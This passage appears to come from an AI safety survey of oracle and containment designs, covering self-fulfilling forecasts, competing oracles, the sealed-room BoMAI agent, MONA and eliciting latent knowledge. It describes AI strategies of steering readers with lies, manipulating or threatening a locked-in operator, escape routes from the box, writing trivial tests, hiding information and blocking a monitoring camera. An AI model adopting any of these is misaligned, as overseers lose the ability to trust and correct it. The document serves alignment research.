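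To avoid the result, the operators have to restrict how readers respond, score something other than a single forecast against a single outcome, or make several oracles compete in a zero-sum game.

### Two ways around the impossibility result

One solution is to reward the oracle according to how well the decision turns out. This assumes that the reader always chooses the action with the best expected result according to the forecast. If the hospital wants to cure patients, it gives the oracle a score of 1 for each cure and 0 otherwise. The oracle then scores 0.5 on average if the hospital chooses A and 0.25 if it chooses B, so it gains nothing by hiding the better treatment.

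This payment alone doesn't ensure accurate numbers, because any forecast that ranks A above B earns the same amount. The operators can fix this by adding an accuracy bonus. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the actions' expected results, so that the oracle never gains by changing the decision. In the hospital example the difference is 0.25, so the bonus could be 0.2 times one minus the squared error.

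| Forecasts for A and B | Treatment chosen | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | A | 0.65 |
| 60% and 25% | A | 0.648 |
| 20% and 25% | B | 0.4125 |

The honest report now gets the highest score, although the oracle would score just as well if it lowered its forecast for B. The operators need to know roughly how much better one action is than another before they ask. They also have to assign a value to every result.

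A more serious problem for oracle safety is that this reward gives the oracle a stake in the outcome. An oracle rewarded for cures would benefit from any influence over patients or their records, but Boeken and colleagues' proof assumes that it can affect the outcome only through the choice of treatment. That may be reasonable if the hospital sees only two numbers. If the oracle could answer in free text, it would have a reason to look for persuasive messages.

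The other solution still rewards accuracy but removes the part of the score that the oracle can improve by steering the outcome. If the operators penalise only the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, every fixed point has a penalty of zero and every other report has a larger one. In the two opening examples, the best reports become 0.429 and 0.5.

The operators don't know the true probability, so they have to estimate this penalty from repeated outcomes. Suppose n similar patients receive the same treatment after the same forecast r, and a fraction m of them recover. An estimate that is correct on average is

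(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for chance, since m usually differs from r even when the forecast is perfect. Two patients are enough for the formula, which then reduces to (r − y₁)(r − y₂), the product of the two errors, where y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative, but this doesn't affect an oracle that maximises its expected reward, because expected reward depends only on the estimate's average.

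This method works much better for hospitals, which treat many similar patients, than for newspapers. A particular bank can't fail twice under the same conditions, so its operators have no second outcome to use.

The penalty also fails to discourage some misleading forecasts when the hospital always follows the forecast. If the oracle reports 20 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, the hospital uses only B. The forecast for B is correct, so the penalty is zero even if the forecast for A is wrong, and the oracle neither gains nor loses by misleading the hospital. If the hospital sometimes assigns treatments at random, so that patients receive both after any forecast, the penalty is zero only when both forecasts are correct. Randomisation solves the problem here, though it isn't enough to repair ordinary squared error.

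### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and the oracle reports only fixed points, someone still has to decide that a bank run is bad, because forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent in the bank example all have a penalty of zero. One later design finds the fixed points first and leaves the choice between them to separate code.

Sometimes no forecast is both accurate and harmless. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing, and a chance of f(p) = 0.2 + 0.75p if it prints a forecast of p. The only accurate forecast is 80 per cent, but publishing it would raise the chance of failure to 80 per cent. A counterfactual oracle would say 20 per cent, but publishing this would raise the chance to 35 per cent. Publishing 0 would keep it at 20 per cent, but the forecast would be false, and readers would learn to distrust the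 newspaper. The best decision for depositors is probably to publish nothing.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an oracle that reports fixed points only when there is a single, desirable one. To apply this rule, the operators need to know before they publish how readers will react, and they may have to ask the oracle. They should ask in private, because an answer that only the operators read can't start a run on the bank.

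## Two competing oracles advising on a decision

People often consult a forecaster because they have to choose between actions. They can ask an oracle conditional questions, such as "What will happen if we do A?" and "What will happen if we do B?" But as in the hospital example, the operators can score only the forecast for the action the reader takes.

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.8, action B succeeds with probability 0.05, and the reader takes whichever has the higher forecast. The operators penalise the oracle by the squared error of its forecast for the action taken. If the oracle is honest, the reader takes A, and the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the oracle lies about A and calls it hopeless, the reader takes B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, because near-certain failure is easy to predict.

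Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring rule doesn't help if the rule is symmetric and the reader always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the operators never have to say which outcomes are good. A rule that rewards cures, as in the hospital example, is not symmetric.

### Taking every action with some probability

Economists encountered the same problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on what will happen under each possible action, the decision maker picks an action after seeing the prices, and bets on the other actions are canceled.

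In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60 per cent and developer B's at 80 per cent. An expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80 per cent. The market pays experts for improving the forecast for whichever developer is hired, so an honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right. If the expert instead drives B's figure below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for correcting A's forecast.

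The remedy has two parts. The decision maker takes every action with some probability, and the operators divide each score by the probability of the action taken. In the opening example, suppose the reader takes the better-looking action 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent of the time. An honest oracle's expected penalty is

0.99 × (0.16 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.0475 / 0.01) = 0.2075

The probabilities cancel, so the oracle can't reduce its penalty by changing them. If it calls A hopeless, its expected squared error on A is 0.8, and its total penalty rises to 0.8475. Without the division, lying would bring the lower expected penalty, about 0.055 compared with about 0.159 for honesty, because a 1 per cent risk of exposure would add little to it.

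Chen and colleagues also prove that oracles have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker has some chance of taking each one. If the decision maker never takes action B, two oracles whose beliefs differ only about B expect the same score from any report, so no scoring rule can make each strictly prefer its own honest report.

The reader therefore has to take B occasionally, even though it fails 95 per cent of the time. Taking B less often makes the payments larger, since a probability of one in a million multiplies the score by a million. Suppose the operators have a budget of 100 and the unadjusted payment for any action could be as high as 1. Each action then needs a probability of at least 1 per cent. With 20 actions, the best action can have a probability of at most 81 per cent, and with more than 100 actions, no rule can stay within the budget.

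People may also refuse to act on a random choice. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to occasionally hire the slower developer isn't credible. The problem is much worse if one of the options might be a catastrophe. Nobody should take such an action just because a random number generator selected it, but if the reader of the forecasts refuses to take it, an oracle can rule out any action by forecasting a catastrophe.

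### Paying each oracle its score minus the other's

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the incentive without requiring random decisions. The operators put the same questions to two oracles, X and Y, and pay each one its own score for the chosen action minus the other's. If an action succeeds with probability q, and X and Y forecast x and y, the expected squared errors are q(1 − q) + (x − q)² and q(1 − q) + (y − q)². X's expected reward is Y's error minus its own:

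(y − q)² − (x − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which a single oracle can shrink by steering the reader, has disappeared. An outcome that is easier to predict helps X and Y equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

When the oracles disagree, the reader in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this rule to the opening example.

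| X's forecasts for A and B | Y's forecasts for A and B | Action taken | X's expected reward | Y's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 5% | 80%, 5% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 5% | 80%, 5% | A | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0%, 5% | 0%, 5% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 90% | 80%, 5% | B | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% | B | 0 | 0 |

X now loses 0.64 by telling the lie that benefited a single oracle. If both oracles tell it, each nets zero, but either could gain 0.64 by switching to the truth.

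Hudson's proof generalises this reasoning. It assumes both oracles know the true probabilities, and it concerns equilibria, meaning pairs of reports where neither oracle could do better by changing only its own.

1. Both oracles expect zero in any equilibrium. Their rewards always add up to zero, and either can guarantee zero by copying the other.
2. No action can look better than the best action really is. If one did, the reader would take an overrated action. While one oracle kept exaggerating, the other could tell the truth about that action without changing the reader's choice, and would earn more than zero.
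3. Neither oracle can underrate the best action. If one did, the other could report it truthfully. The reader would believe the more favourable forecast and take that action, and the honest oracle would again earn more than zero.

In every equilibrium, then, the reader takes the best action and both forecasts for it are correct.

Hudson illustrates the difference with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. A single oracle that gives one figure scores best by reporting exactly 70 per cent, which denies them the care. If the unit asks for a forecast under each option, a single oracle reports 90 per cent without extra care and something higher with it, so the patients still don't get it. Two competing oracles report 90 per cent without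 extra care and 20 per cent with it.

The guarantee is weaker for actions the reader doesn't take, because an oracle gains nothing by being honest or by lying about them. Lies about these actions are limited only because the other oracle can exploit a large one. Suppose a third action, C, succeeds 70 per cent of the time and Y calls it hopeless. X can claim that C's chance is slightly above 80 per cent, so that the reader takes C, and then win because its forecast is closer to the truth. This threat keeps forecasts for C between 60 and 80 per cent. It puts almost no limit on forecasts for B, which can be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, because X would have to exaggerate B's chance by 75 points to get the reader to take it.

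The reader could make every forecast honest by always taking an action on which the oracles disagree, if there is one. This works only in theory, because the reader would have to take B even if one oracle forecast 5 per cent for it and the other 5.1.

A reader who hears two conflicting forecasts may also think it reckless to believe the more favourable one. With two oracles, a reader who maximises expected value can average the forecasts instead, but with more oracles averaging can fail. Suppose 25 oracles all give A no chance of success and B a 5 per cent chance. If one of them instead reported 100 per cent for A and 0 for B, the averages would move only to 4 and 4.8 per cent. The reader would still choose B, so the oracle would gain nothing by dissenting.

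### Is competition the only way?

Hudson proves that any symmetric rule that works for readers with any consistent preferences must give each oracle a proper score minus the average score of the other oracles, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the others' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build the competition deliberately.

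The theorem covers only symmetric rules. Operators who can put a value on the result can more simply reward one oracle in proportion to that value for recommending an action, and reward another with an ordinary proper score for forecasting what the recommended action will do. This works even if the oracles know different things. But the recommending oracle then has a stake in the outcome, like the hospital's oracle when it was rewarded for cures. Hudson's rule avoids this, which seems a good reason to prefer it for a very capable oracle.

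### Many actions and random choices

Conditional questions prevent steering only if the actions are specific enough. Hudson describes a diner who asks about restaurants but not about dishes. The forecasts can still influence what the diner orders, for example by making a cheap dish seem like the only safe choice. Specifying every detail solves this but produces an enormous list of actions.

The reader can search the list by splitting it in half. The oracles forecast what will happen if the reader chooses from each half, and the reader keeps the better half, splits it and asks again. A list of 1,024 actions takes 10 comparisons and a million takes about 20. The oracles still have an incentive to report honestly because the last comparison is between two single actions, the case the proof covers. They can therefore expect the search to find the best action in whichever half the reader keeps,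 and they forecast the result of that action.

As a further shortcut, an oracle first predicts which action the reader will end up choosing. The reader then compares that action with all the others together, and if the prediction is right, no more comparisons are needed.

Some readers may want reliable forecasts for actions they don't take. For example, a developer might use forecasts to train another AI, rewarding it for proposing actions with good predicted results. If the forecasts were biased towards predictable actions, the AI would learn to propose those. With two competing oracles, readers who randomise get honest forecasts for every action they have some chance of taking, under mild conditions on how the probabilities respond to the forecasts. They could, for example, take A 98 per cent of the time, C 2 per cent, and B never. Unlike Chen and colleagues' remedy, this doesn't require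 anyone to risk an action they would reject if they knew the truth.

### Experiments with small networks

Hudson tested the rule in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated reader with random preferences usually took the action with the best forecast.

Hudson designed the training method to encourage steering. Each update accounted for how changing the forecasts would affect the reader's choice, so a model could improve its score by making the reader choose something easier to predict. Hudson compared this baseline with two kinds of competition. In the exact version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts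 from one model.

The baseline became the most accurate about the actions the reader took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the reader's results stopped improving. Under both kinds of competition, both measures of accuracy kept rising, and the reader ended up with better results. The differences from the baseline were statistically significant.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. As a comparison, Hudson retrained some of them without competition, using updates that ignored the effect on the reader's choice. Hudson's training curves show that competition between the two dropout forecasts removed the steering faster than this retraining did. The competing models also levelled off at a higher accuracy, with better results for the reader, and this advantage was statistically significant. The exact version did about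 as well as the comparison, but did not differ significantly from the dropout version. The main results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors or trained the models on historical data first.

It makes sense that exact competition matched the comparison. Two identical forecasts always get the same score, so changing the reader's choice can't change the difference between them. Only the ordinary push towards accuracy remains in the update, and developers could get that more easily by never including the reader's choice.

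The dropout version did help, though Hudson can only speculate about why. A model that has learned to steer gives some good actions such bad forecasts that the reader rarely takes them, so training rarely corrects the forecasts. If two forecasts of such an action differ slightly, the more accurate one scores better when the reader takes it, which may let training start correcting them. In an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) suggested instead that dropout helped because the reader tried a wider range of actions.

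The experiments show that the incentive works as intended in very small networks. They did not test oracles that deliberately choose their forecasts to maximise their score, or oracles that developers have selected from many for their high scores, although competition would matter most for these.

### When the oracles know different things

The proof depends on both oracles knowing the true probabilities. Suppose Y knows nothing and always says 50 per cent. Its squared error is then always 0.25, so X's reward is 0.25 minus its own squared error, and X has the same incentives as a single oracle. Suppose also that the reader averages the forecasts. If X is honest, the reader takes A and X's expected reward is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If X tells the original lie, that A is hopeless, the averages are 25 per cent for A and 27.5 per cent for B, so the reader takes B and X's expected reward rises to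 0.25 − 0.0475 = 0.2025.

Even if Y isn't completely ignorant, X has a reason to steer the reader towards the actions Y understands least, just as the expert in the decision market gained by getting the manager to hire developer A. Believing the more favourable forecast doesn't always prevent this. Suppose Y puts A at 40 per cent and B at 50 per cent. If X is honest, the reader takes A and X expects 0.16. If X calls A hopeless but is honest about B, the reader takes B on Y's advice and X expects 0.2025.

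Hudson tried to extend the theorem to oracles with private information and failed. In a project report on the funding site Manifund, Hudson says a solution is unlikely without unrealistic assumptions, but also less urgent if the competitors are two versions of the same model. The dropout experiments partly support the second claim, but dropout makes the forecasts differ at random, so neither competitor can learn where the other is consistently weak.

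Markets are attractive partly because they can combine what different people know, and using two versions of one model gives up that advantage. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated decision markets to combine the different information held by self-interested agents, which learned from strictly proper decision scores.

### When the oracles act together

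Two copies of a model have the same information, but their choices may also be correlated. Such correlation made a deal profitable for two counterfactual oracles. Here the oracles' rewards always sum to zero, so a deal can't raise their combined reward, and they have no reason to collude for the sake of their scores.

They have no reason to be honest either. If X and Y always give the same forecasts, they get zero whether they tell the truth, call A hopeless or exaggerate B, as the table shows. Even a slight preference for something other than the score, such as an action that would lead to their release, could then decide what they say. Honesty maximizes an oracle's expected score only if it treats the other's forecast as fixed. Hudson's training method holds that forecast fixed when updating the model, but that doesn't guarantee that a more capable oracle would reason the same way.

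Very different oracles would be less likely to collude but more likely to know different things, and unequal knowledge gives an oracle a direct incentive to lie. Similar models trained to compete are therefore probably the better compromise.

### When nobody can measure the result

Like a counterfactual oracle, the two competing oracles need a result that the operators can measure within a reasonable time, and they predict whatever the operators measure.

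Suppose a treatment suppresses a symptom in 95 per cent of patients but cures only 30 per cent, and the hospital counts every patient without the symptom as cured. Both oracles will forecast 95 per cent. If X reported 30 per cent while Y still reported 95, X would expect to lose 0.65² ≈ 0.42. The competition would therefore penalise an oracle for reporting the true cure rate, just as it penalises lies about the hospital's records.

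## Sealing the questioner in with the AI: the boxed myopic agent

Counterfactual and competing oracles need a result that the operators can measure, so they don't suit questions about whether an argument is sound or a research plan is promising. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let a person judge the answers instead, and lock that person in a room with the AI until the judging is over. They call the design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. An episode runs as follows:

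1. An operator enters the room, and the door locks.
2. The agent prints a text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the agent gets zero for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

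The agent maximises its total reward for the current episode and ignores later ones. A counterfactual oracle gets its reward before anyone reads its answer, but here the operator reads the answer before the reward is given. The locked door therefore has to keep the answer's effects inside until the rewards are final.

In a causal diagram of the design, arrows run from the agent's answers to the room, including the operator, and from the room to the rewards for that episode. Another arrow runs from the room to the outside world, but only after the episode ends, and one runs back from the outside world to the room in the next episode. An answer can therefore affect the outside world, but the outside world can change only later rewards, which the agent doesn't count. Money, copies of itself or control of a government would arrive too late to increase the rewards it does count. Cohen and colleagues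 call such an agent unambitious.

The room has to stop information from leaving while the door is locked. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each layer and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams and can't reach the computer, which is in a concrete wall. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years. They think a large company could afford the room.

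### How the agent could learn the wrong model

The diagram describes the real room, but the agent acts on a model it has to learn. It starts by giving some weight to every model it considers, then raises or lowers each weight according to how well that model predicts what happens. At the start of each episode, it picks the model with the most weight and plans with it.

Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. One model predicts the reward that the operator types. Another predicts the number that ends up in the cell, even if someone changes it after the door opens. If nobody has tampered with the cell, the two models have made identical predictions, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to prefer the first. An agent that adopted the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would eventually alter the cell.

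To make the agent prefer the first model, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory. Each model is a program with a limited amount of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. If the limit is ℓ cells, the model's starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The first model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is locked and bring it up to date between episodes, when memory is free. The second has to work out an answer's consequences in the outside world before it can predict the reward for that answer, so it should need more memory during the episode.

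If the second model needs 20 more cells than the first and β is one half, it starts with about a millionth of the first model's weight (2⁻²⁰). Since both models predict equally well, the ratio between their weights stays the same.

A program can also store information in its internal states, which the 2019 penalty doesn't count. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) closes this loophole by counting each doubling of the number of states as one more cell.

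The penalty also slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 20 more cells than a crude one but assigns twice the probability to what happens in each episode. The accurate model catches up after 20 episodes if β is one half, but needs about 200 if β is one thousandth.

### Exploration with a human mentor

To learn which answers earn high rewards, the agent has to try things whose results it can't predict. Letting it choose these experiments itself is dangerous, because a sufficiently curious agent would eventually test even catastrophic actions in case they earned high rewards. So in some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the agent's actions. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to 1.

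The agent begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the mentor's help becomes rarer over time. But the mentor may never become unnecessary. For example, the result allows a probability of 1/i in episode i, which would mean about 7 mentored episodes in the first thousand and 14 in the first million.

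The agent learns from the mentor's episodes what happens when it acts as a person would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. The mentor can also show the agent repeatedly that opening the door early ends the rewards. But the agent can't distinguish the two models using mentored episodes in which nobody tampers with the memory cell, so it still needs the penalty.

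### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on anything in the outside world that the current episode's answers have caused. Their main theorem is

lim P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent adopts is benign) = 1

where the limit is taken as β approaches zero. The proof has three steps:

1. After enough episodes, the agent's model predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
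2. If β is small enough, the agent almost certainly stops adopting models that use more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
3. By assumption, a model that is accurate enough but not benign always uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one, so the agent stops adopting such models.

The second step uses a standard probability result. If the models that use too much memory together start with a millionth of the true model's weight, the chance that they ever overtake it is at most one in a million. The designers can make that starting weight as small as they like by reducing β.

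The first step assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. To ensure this, the agent considers every computable model, so it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could build such an agent and offer it as a theoretical guide for practical systems. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

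The assumption about memory in the third step is the most doubtful. Modelling the room and the outside world plausibly takes more memory than modelling the room alone. But a model could simplify some detail of the room and use the saved memory to represent the outside world crudely. The assumption implies that this can't work once the agent requires enough accuracy, but nobody has proved this.

As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared published neural networks for ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Tasks with more variables generally used wider networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables used only 400, and the networks came from different programmers working on unrelated tasks. They suggest a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains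 it.

### Before the limit

"Asymptotically" in the title means the guarantee applies only in the long run. The theorem gives no time by which the agent becomes unambitious. It allows any finite number of earlier episodes with a dangerous model, and one of these could be enough for a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about this period. They expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no reward after the door opens, and to take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, because it never observes that world directly. This seems reasonable for an agent that starts with no knowledge. The argument would be much weaker for a system that had already learned from a large amount of human writing, because it would know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

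In the comments on his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen and other researchers discussed an earlier version of the design, which penalised slow models instead of those that use a lot of memory. One commenter argued that a guarantee about the long run doesn't need special measures against models like the memory-cell one, because acting on a false model tests it, and the model loses weight if its prediction fails. The agent could then make such mistakes only finitely often. Cohen replied that his approach lets the agent reject a dangerous model without first trying the dangerous plan. That is an advantage, although his theorem doesn't rule out the agent trying such plans before the limit.

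He also considered letting the mentor control all the early episodes, which would help the agent reject some bad models before it took control. But the agent can't check its predictions about its own behaviour while the mentor is acting, so a risky period could still follow.

Wei Dai won the discussion's largest prize, $120, for suggesting that the most successful model might contain simulated aliens. They would predict accurately until the agent trusted the model, and then use a false prediction to influence our world. Cohen later replaced the model-weighting rule that this argument relied on. It isn't clear that the new rule excludes the aliens, because it doesn't penalise memory used between episodes, when they could do much of their planning.

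### What the operator can carry out

While the door is locked, the outside world should learn nothing about the answers. Once it opens, the operator can take out anything they remember, including a scientific idea, a plan or a new political conviction. The agent is useful only if they can do this. The theorem shows that the agent eventually has no incentive to choose these ideas for their effects outside, but not that the ideas are harmless.

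Dai worried that an agent might earn high rewards by converting the operator to a world view that made them generous to it, and that, as a side effect, the operator might then want to spread that view. Cohen answered that a catastrophe would be surprising if the agent wasn't aiming for one. The same consideration makes a counterfactual oracle safer than one with a reason to search for harmful messages. But it is weaker here, because BoMAI does have a reason to search for messages that change the operator's mind, and some of these may also work on other people.

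### Answers that only seem good

The operator gives the rewards, so the agent earns more for a convincing answer than for a correct one that the operator doubts. Anything the operator can't check during the episode is a potential weakness. A flawed cancer treatment may earn the full reward if the flaw would appear only in a clinical trial.

The reward for keeping the door closed can also distort answers. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent correctly says "yes" at the first of ten steps, the operator gives it a reward of 1 and leaves, so it gets nothing for the other nine. If it says "no", it might earn up to 10. Dai suggested giving one reward for the whole episode, which removes this incentive, and Cohen agreed that this was possible.

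Cohen and colleagues mainly reply that deception inside the room isn't catastrophic, so people can discover it and improve the arrangement. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside, and return with a better understanding of why it failed. In another episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Dai objected that this argument would also be designed to persuade, so the researcher would need a counterargument, then a reply to that, and so on. Paul Christiano added that people whose adviser gives only convincing answers may fall behind competitors who use less restricted systems.

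Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be fairly difficult, and suggested adding a second person who could watch the operator and cancel the rewards. The commenter replied that making the operator harder to manipulate would make other ways of escaping more attractive. This is a serious objection only if the room has a weakness.

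The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator stays calm and does nothing, which includes ignoring any useful answers from that episode.

The 2021 paper describes two variants that are meant to reward correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the operator reads the agent's text and then estimates the probability of a future event. The agent's objective is the operator's logarithmic score. If the event occurs, a forecast of 80 per cent scores −0.22 and one of 50 per cent scores −0.69, so the agent benefits from making the operator a better forecaster.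 The agent treats the outcome as independent of its text, so it has no reason to make the event happen.

This variant may not answer the operator's question. In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined asking a similar system how to cure cancer and getting a lesson in economics, because that would improve the operator's forecasts more. He suggested choosing forecasts related to the question. Even then, if most proposed cures fail, the agent might just tell the operator to be pessimistic about all of them.

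### Testing myopic training

Although nobody can build BoMAI, researchers can test whether short-sighted training changes what current systems learn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent takes one action to make an undeserved reward easier to earn later.

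Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. *MONA* instead gives each action credit only for

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer recognises them as useful.

Suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Writing the tests earns no immediate reward. Thorough tests lead to an average reward of 0.6, and trivial ones always lead to a reward of 1. The overseer gives the thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2.

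| Tests | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 1 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write trivial tests, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones.

The experiments used three kinds of environment. The first was a test-writing task like this, and the second gave a language model a chance to hide information in one text for use in the next step. The third, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid world where an agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole and could block the camera that monitored it. Ordinary training led to multi-step reward hacking, and *MONA* prevented it even when the overseer couldn't detect the hacking. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah claim this only for particular cases.

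These results support the idea that developers can remove an incentive by limiting which rewards count, at least in small environments. They don't test the sealed room, since no operator was locked in and no agent had to learn that outside events couldn't affect its reward. The two designs define short-sightedness differently. BoMAI plans across a whole episode, so it could spend the first hour winning the operator's trust and exploit that trust in the second. MONA would reinforce the first hour's behaviour only if that behaviour earned immediate reward or approval. An agent trained with MONA can still learn to deceive the overseer in a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to address. It will also miss good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise.

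The method depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If the overseer waits to see whether the program passes and then approves the tests that led to success, trivial tests earn the highest approval and the original incentive returns. The original paper left open how far approval can depend on results before the protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, takes up this question by reproducing the grid-world experiment and extending it to learned approval. Until there is stronger evidence, developers would be wise to collect the overseer's approval before anyone knows the result.

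## Asking about facts the questioner cannot check

Most of the designs so far score an answer against something people can observe. The counterfactual oracle's automatic scorer compares the answer with the profit a company later reports, and BoMAI's operator judges whatever appears on the screen. Some of the most useful questions have no such check. An engineer may want to know whether a plan has a flaw that no reviewer would notice, but then no reviewer could mark the answer "no flaw" as wrong.

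A latent variable is a fact that the questioner can't observe and so can't use to score an answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI to report what it knows about such facts. They call this problem ELK, after the paper's title.

### The diamond in the vault

In one example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

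A plan can produce footage that looks good without keeping the diamond safe. For example, it might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want the diamond stolen, because the search selects plans only for how the footage looks.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. Extra cameras would also help, but a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool all of them.

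People can train the reporter on simple cases. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that anyone watching can tell what happened, and reward the reporter for correct answers. They hope it will keep answering correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. An honest reporter translates the predictor's representation of the diamond's location into ordinary language. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter checks whether the diamond's recorded position is on the pedestal. An evaluator simulator uses only the footage and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

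The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Evaluator simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training questions include only cases like the first two rows, because people would mislabel cases like the third. The reporters therefore earn the same score in training. They differ only when the evaluators are mistaken, which is when people most need an honest answer.

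Mistakes in the training labels make this problem worse because training then favours the simulator over the honest reporter. Suppose the evaluators are fooled in 10 of 10,000 training cases. The simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the honest reporter matches 9,990.

### Honesty and truth in a causal diagram

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to describe the problem, as Everitt and colleagues did for the counterfactual oracle. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the AI's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a decision shows what the AI can observe when it makes that decision.

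The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess about the sunshine. The diagram shows this with arrows from the sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the AI's answer. The developers see only the same reports, so they can't check the guess, and the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward.

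Friedl and colleagues keep the distinction between truthfulness and honesty, and define the honest answer as the value the AI considers most likely, given its observations and its model of the world. If the AI believes there is a 60 per cent chance that it was sunny, 20 per cent that it was rainy and 20 per cent that it was foggy, then "sunny" is the honest answer, even if it was in fact foggy.

A football referee can give an honest but false answer in two ways. In the first, he relies on linesmen who judge offside correctly 99 per cent of the time, and he repeats their mistakes when they make them. Nobody with his information could have done better. In the second, his linesmen are always right, but he wrongly believes they were bribed, so he ignores them and disallows a good goal. He is reporting what he believes, but his model of the world is wrong.

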